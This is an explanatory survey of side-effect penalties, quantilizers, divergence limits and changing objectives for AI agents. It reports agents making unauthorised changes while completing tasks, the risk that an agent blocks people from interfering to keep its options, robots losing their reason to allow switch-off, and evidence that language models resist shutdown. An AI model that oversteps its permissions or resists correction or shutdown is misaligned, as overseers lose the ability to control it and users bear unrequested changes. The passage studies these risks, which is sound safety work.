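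It may seem odd that an agent should protect its ability to pursue random goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a justification, which is that the agent will learn its true objective only later. They compare it to a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere within easy reach of many possible customers. If the agent has the same probability p of learning the true objective at every step, the best policy until then maximises:

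(1 − p) × expected reward now + p × expected value of pursuing the true objective from here

Suppose one place pays 1 point per step and leaves the agent with a future worth 40 points on average, and another pays 0.9 and leaves it with a future worth 50. The better place to stay depends on how soon the agent expects a correction:

| Chance of correction per step | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
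| 0.1% | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 2.95 | 3.36 |

An agent that expects its objective to be corrected soon has a reason to keep its options open. This argument for impact penalties therefore depends on people eventually noticing what is wrong with the objective and being able to change it. The researchers also acknowledge the risk that an agent could preserve its own options by preventing people from interfering.

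The researchers tested attainable utility preservation by revealing a new objective after ten steps, using 1,000 random objectives in each of two grids. In the grid with the crate, the cautious agent did better than an ordinary one on 78 per cent of them. In the grid where the side effect was bumping into a person, it did better on only 49 per cent, and the researchers are unsure why. On an objective that penalised the side effect, it did far better in both grids. In these tests, keeping options open protected what people cared about but did not help with every goal.

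### Penalties for language-model agents

Today's agents still cause the kind of damage these penalties are meant to prevent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change, such as writing to the wrong record. Violations were most common with ambiguous requests, occurring in 38.8 per cent of runs, compared with an average of 8.4 per cent for other kinds of trap. *VeriHarm-Bench* uses the term "harmful success" for such results, because a finished task may reassure the user that nothing went wrong.

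Nobody can calculate relative reachability for a real computer, since it requires comparing every pair of states. A substitute that needs less computation is to block actions that are hard to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a system called POLAR that does this. It also mentions a common standard for connecting models to software, which lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Blocking irreversible actions rules out many useful ones, such as sending an email. It also would not make an agent ask what an ambiguous request means. None of the paper's training methods taught its agents to ask when they faced ambiguous contacts in new tasks.

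Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposed action and for a safe default, such as handing the decision back to a person. After every action, the system updates the strength of the penalty:

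new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target)

A violation counts as a loss of 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one violation, which keeps violations to about one in 20 actions. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. The method assumes that someone recognises each violation afterwards. It also controls only how often violations happen, which may not be enough when a single one could be an irreversible disaster.

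### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent could also be designed to treat its stated objective as an imperfect guide to what its designer wants. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment she wrote it for. In their main example, she trains a robot to navigate grass and dirt paths, and it later encounters lava, which she never considered. Any score for lava would have produced the same good behaviour in training, so the stated objective isn't evidence that lava is harmless.

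Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks that crossing lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, with equal probability. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected score will cross to save a few steps. Its designer also has to make it cautious, for example by having it judge each route by its worst plausible score. But it would then also avoid a new carpet until someone told it carpets were safe, and in unfamiliar surroundings it might hardly move.

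Krakovna and colleagues point out that this method assumes the objective is correct for the training environment. If the training room contained a vase that the designer forgot to mention in the objective, the robot would treat the omission as evidence that she did not mind losing the vase.

A more serious problem arises if the true objective is not among the possibilities the agent considers. Take the person who chooses the slower of two cleaning routes because a baby is asleep next door. Suppose the robot knows nothing about babies and considers only whether she likes slow routes or fast ones, and each choice she makes is four times as likely if she likes slow ones. After ten such choices, the evidence favours that explanation by:

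4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 1

The robot is now almost certain of something false, so it sees little point in asking her, and it will keep taking the slow route after the baby has gone home. A robot that lets people switch it off only because it is unsure what they want could lose that reason too, as in cases Ryan Carey described in 2018. Designers can add a hypothesis that she cares about something else entirely, so that the robot keeps some doubt. But this hypothesis does not predict what she wants, so it can only give the robot a reason to ask or hold back.

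### Searching less hard

If an optimiser causes harm by finding extreme options, designers can also limit how extreme its choices are. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a trusted source of options, such as the plans that competent people would produce. It ranks these by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the very best. With q at 1 per cent, an option in the top group becomes at most 100 times as likely as before, and everything else becomes impossible. So for any kind of harm:

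expected harm ≤ expected harm from the trusted source ÷ q

If one in a million of the trusted plans would be disastrous, choosing at random from the top 1 per cent gives at most a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. The bound also covers disasters nobody has imagined, because its proof does not depend on what the harm is.

People still have to know that the trusted source is safe, and rare disasters are hard to rule out from experience. They would need to see about three million plans without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a million. The bound also weakens when an agent makes a series of choices. If the agent selects from the top 1 per cent three times, a particular combination of choices can become 100³, or a million, times as likely, so the bound gives no protection against a one-in-a-million disaster that needs all three.

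A quantilizer is unlikely to pick the best options as well as the worst. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, choosing at random from the top 1 per cent has at most a one in ten million chance of finding it. A designer can lower q to raise the chance of an exceptional plan, but this raises the bound on harm by the same factor.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The usual penalty on a chatbot for straying from its earlier behaviour limits optimisation in a related way. Marklund and colleagues study this kind of limit in Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent chooses probabilities for its policies so as to maximise:

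λ × expected score − divergence from the starting policies

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. The starting policies are those that look best to someone with no information about the world or people's values. The theorem requires only that some of these might really be better than others. Then, however few bits of information about people's values the designer can convey, some objective within that limit, optimised at some pressure above zero, gives a better expected result than the contemporary baseline.

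An invented example shows why optimisation pressure matters. Suppose there are a million starting policies. Half are worth 0.4, and the rest are worth 0.6, except for one disaster worth −1. The objective gives the 0.4 policies 0 points and the 0.6 policies 1 point, but mistakenly gives the disaster 10.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
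| 0.8 | 0.18% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

A little pressure improves the result, but slightly too much ruins it. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable pressure and objective exist, but not that designers can find them. Even at a pressure of 0.8, where the average is best, the disaster is more than 1,800 times as likely as at the start, so someone who watched only the average might miss the danger. A quantilizer that chose from the top half of these policies would reach an expected value of 0.60, with a two-in-a-million chance of disaster.

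The methods differ more when a reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a chatbot normally gives a certain answer once in a trillion attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.03 bits, because the other 999 answers are as before. But if the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a million points, the average score rises by about 1,000. The penalty limits only the total divergence, not how much more likely any one answer becomes, so it barely restrains this change. Choosing from the top 1 per cent would have kept the answer's probability to at most one in ten billion.

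A quantilizer's bound on harm still holds when errors are heavy-tailed, but the errors can remove the quantilizer's benefit. If the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, the top 1 per cent of actions may be no better on average than the rest, and the designer would be accepting up to 100 times the risk for no gain.

### Changing the goal along the way

All of these methods allow the objective to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what happens if people can replace it while the robot works. They first take the worst case, in which the robot may destroy any amount of an attribute the objective leaves out for a tiny gain elsewhere. People can then guarantee no loss only by switching the robot off immediately, which also prevents any gain.

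They get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes nothing, so it gives up an unmentioned attribute only to gain more of something in its objective. People should then put in the objective whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommender example, where the budget limits the sum of the squares, this works out as:

value per unit of budget = 1 ÷ (2 × current level)

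At the start, revenue and engagement stand at 2 and return 0.25 each, while diversity and well-being stand at 6 and return about 0.08 each. The designers were therefore right to begin with revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, each returns 0.1, and any further trade lowers the true value. People who check often enough can stop the program there, with a true value of 20 instead of the 14.1 it would eventually reach. The guarantee holds only if the program changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and does not stop them from changing its objective.

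The robot could instead keep every unmentioned attribute fixed. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, revenue and engagement can rise to about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the robot can't make useful trades with the fixed attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two ideas leads to the best possible state. In the combined method, people choose the attributes with the highest and lowest returns at each stage, and the robot trades only between those.

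Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this requires. They would have to measure every attribute, since any of them might need to be added to the objective at some point, and know how much each one contributes to true value. The robot would also have to keep constant some attributes that nobody can measure. Using several proxies at once can help, but all of them may miss the same thing.

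He suggests a weaker rule, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the sycophantic version of ChatGPT within days of noticing the problem. The rule does not guarantee any improvement, because things may get worse from the beginning. It also does not guarantee the best result, because it stops at temporary setbacks. For example, it would halt a kitchen renovation when the owners lose their sink, even if the finished kitchen would be better.

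A similar precaution, early stopping, ends an AI system's training before it has fully optimised its proxy reward. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues devised a method that stops training before true performance can start to fall, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. If that limit is loose, training has to stop early even when the proxy is good.

Neth's rule avoids that calculation, but it works only if people notice a decline in time. The English hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments was meeting its target while patients were losing their sight. Even when people see a decline, they may not know the cause. A natural disaster could make a good policy look harmful, and good luck could hide the damage from a bad one. The rule also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist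 shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks making a system accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.
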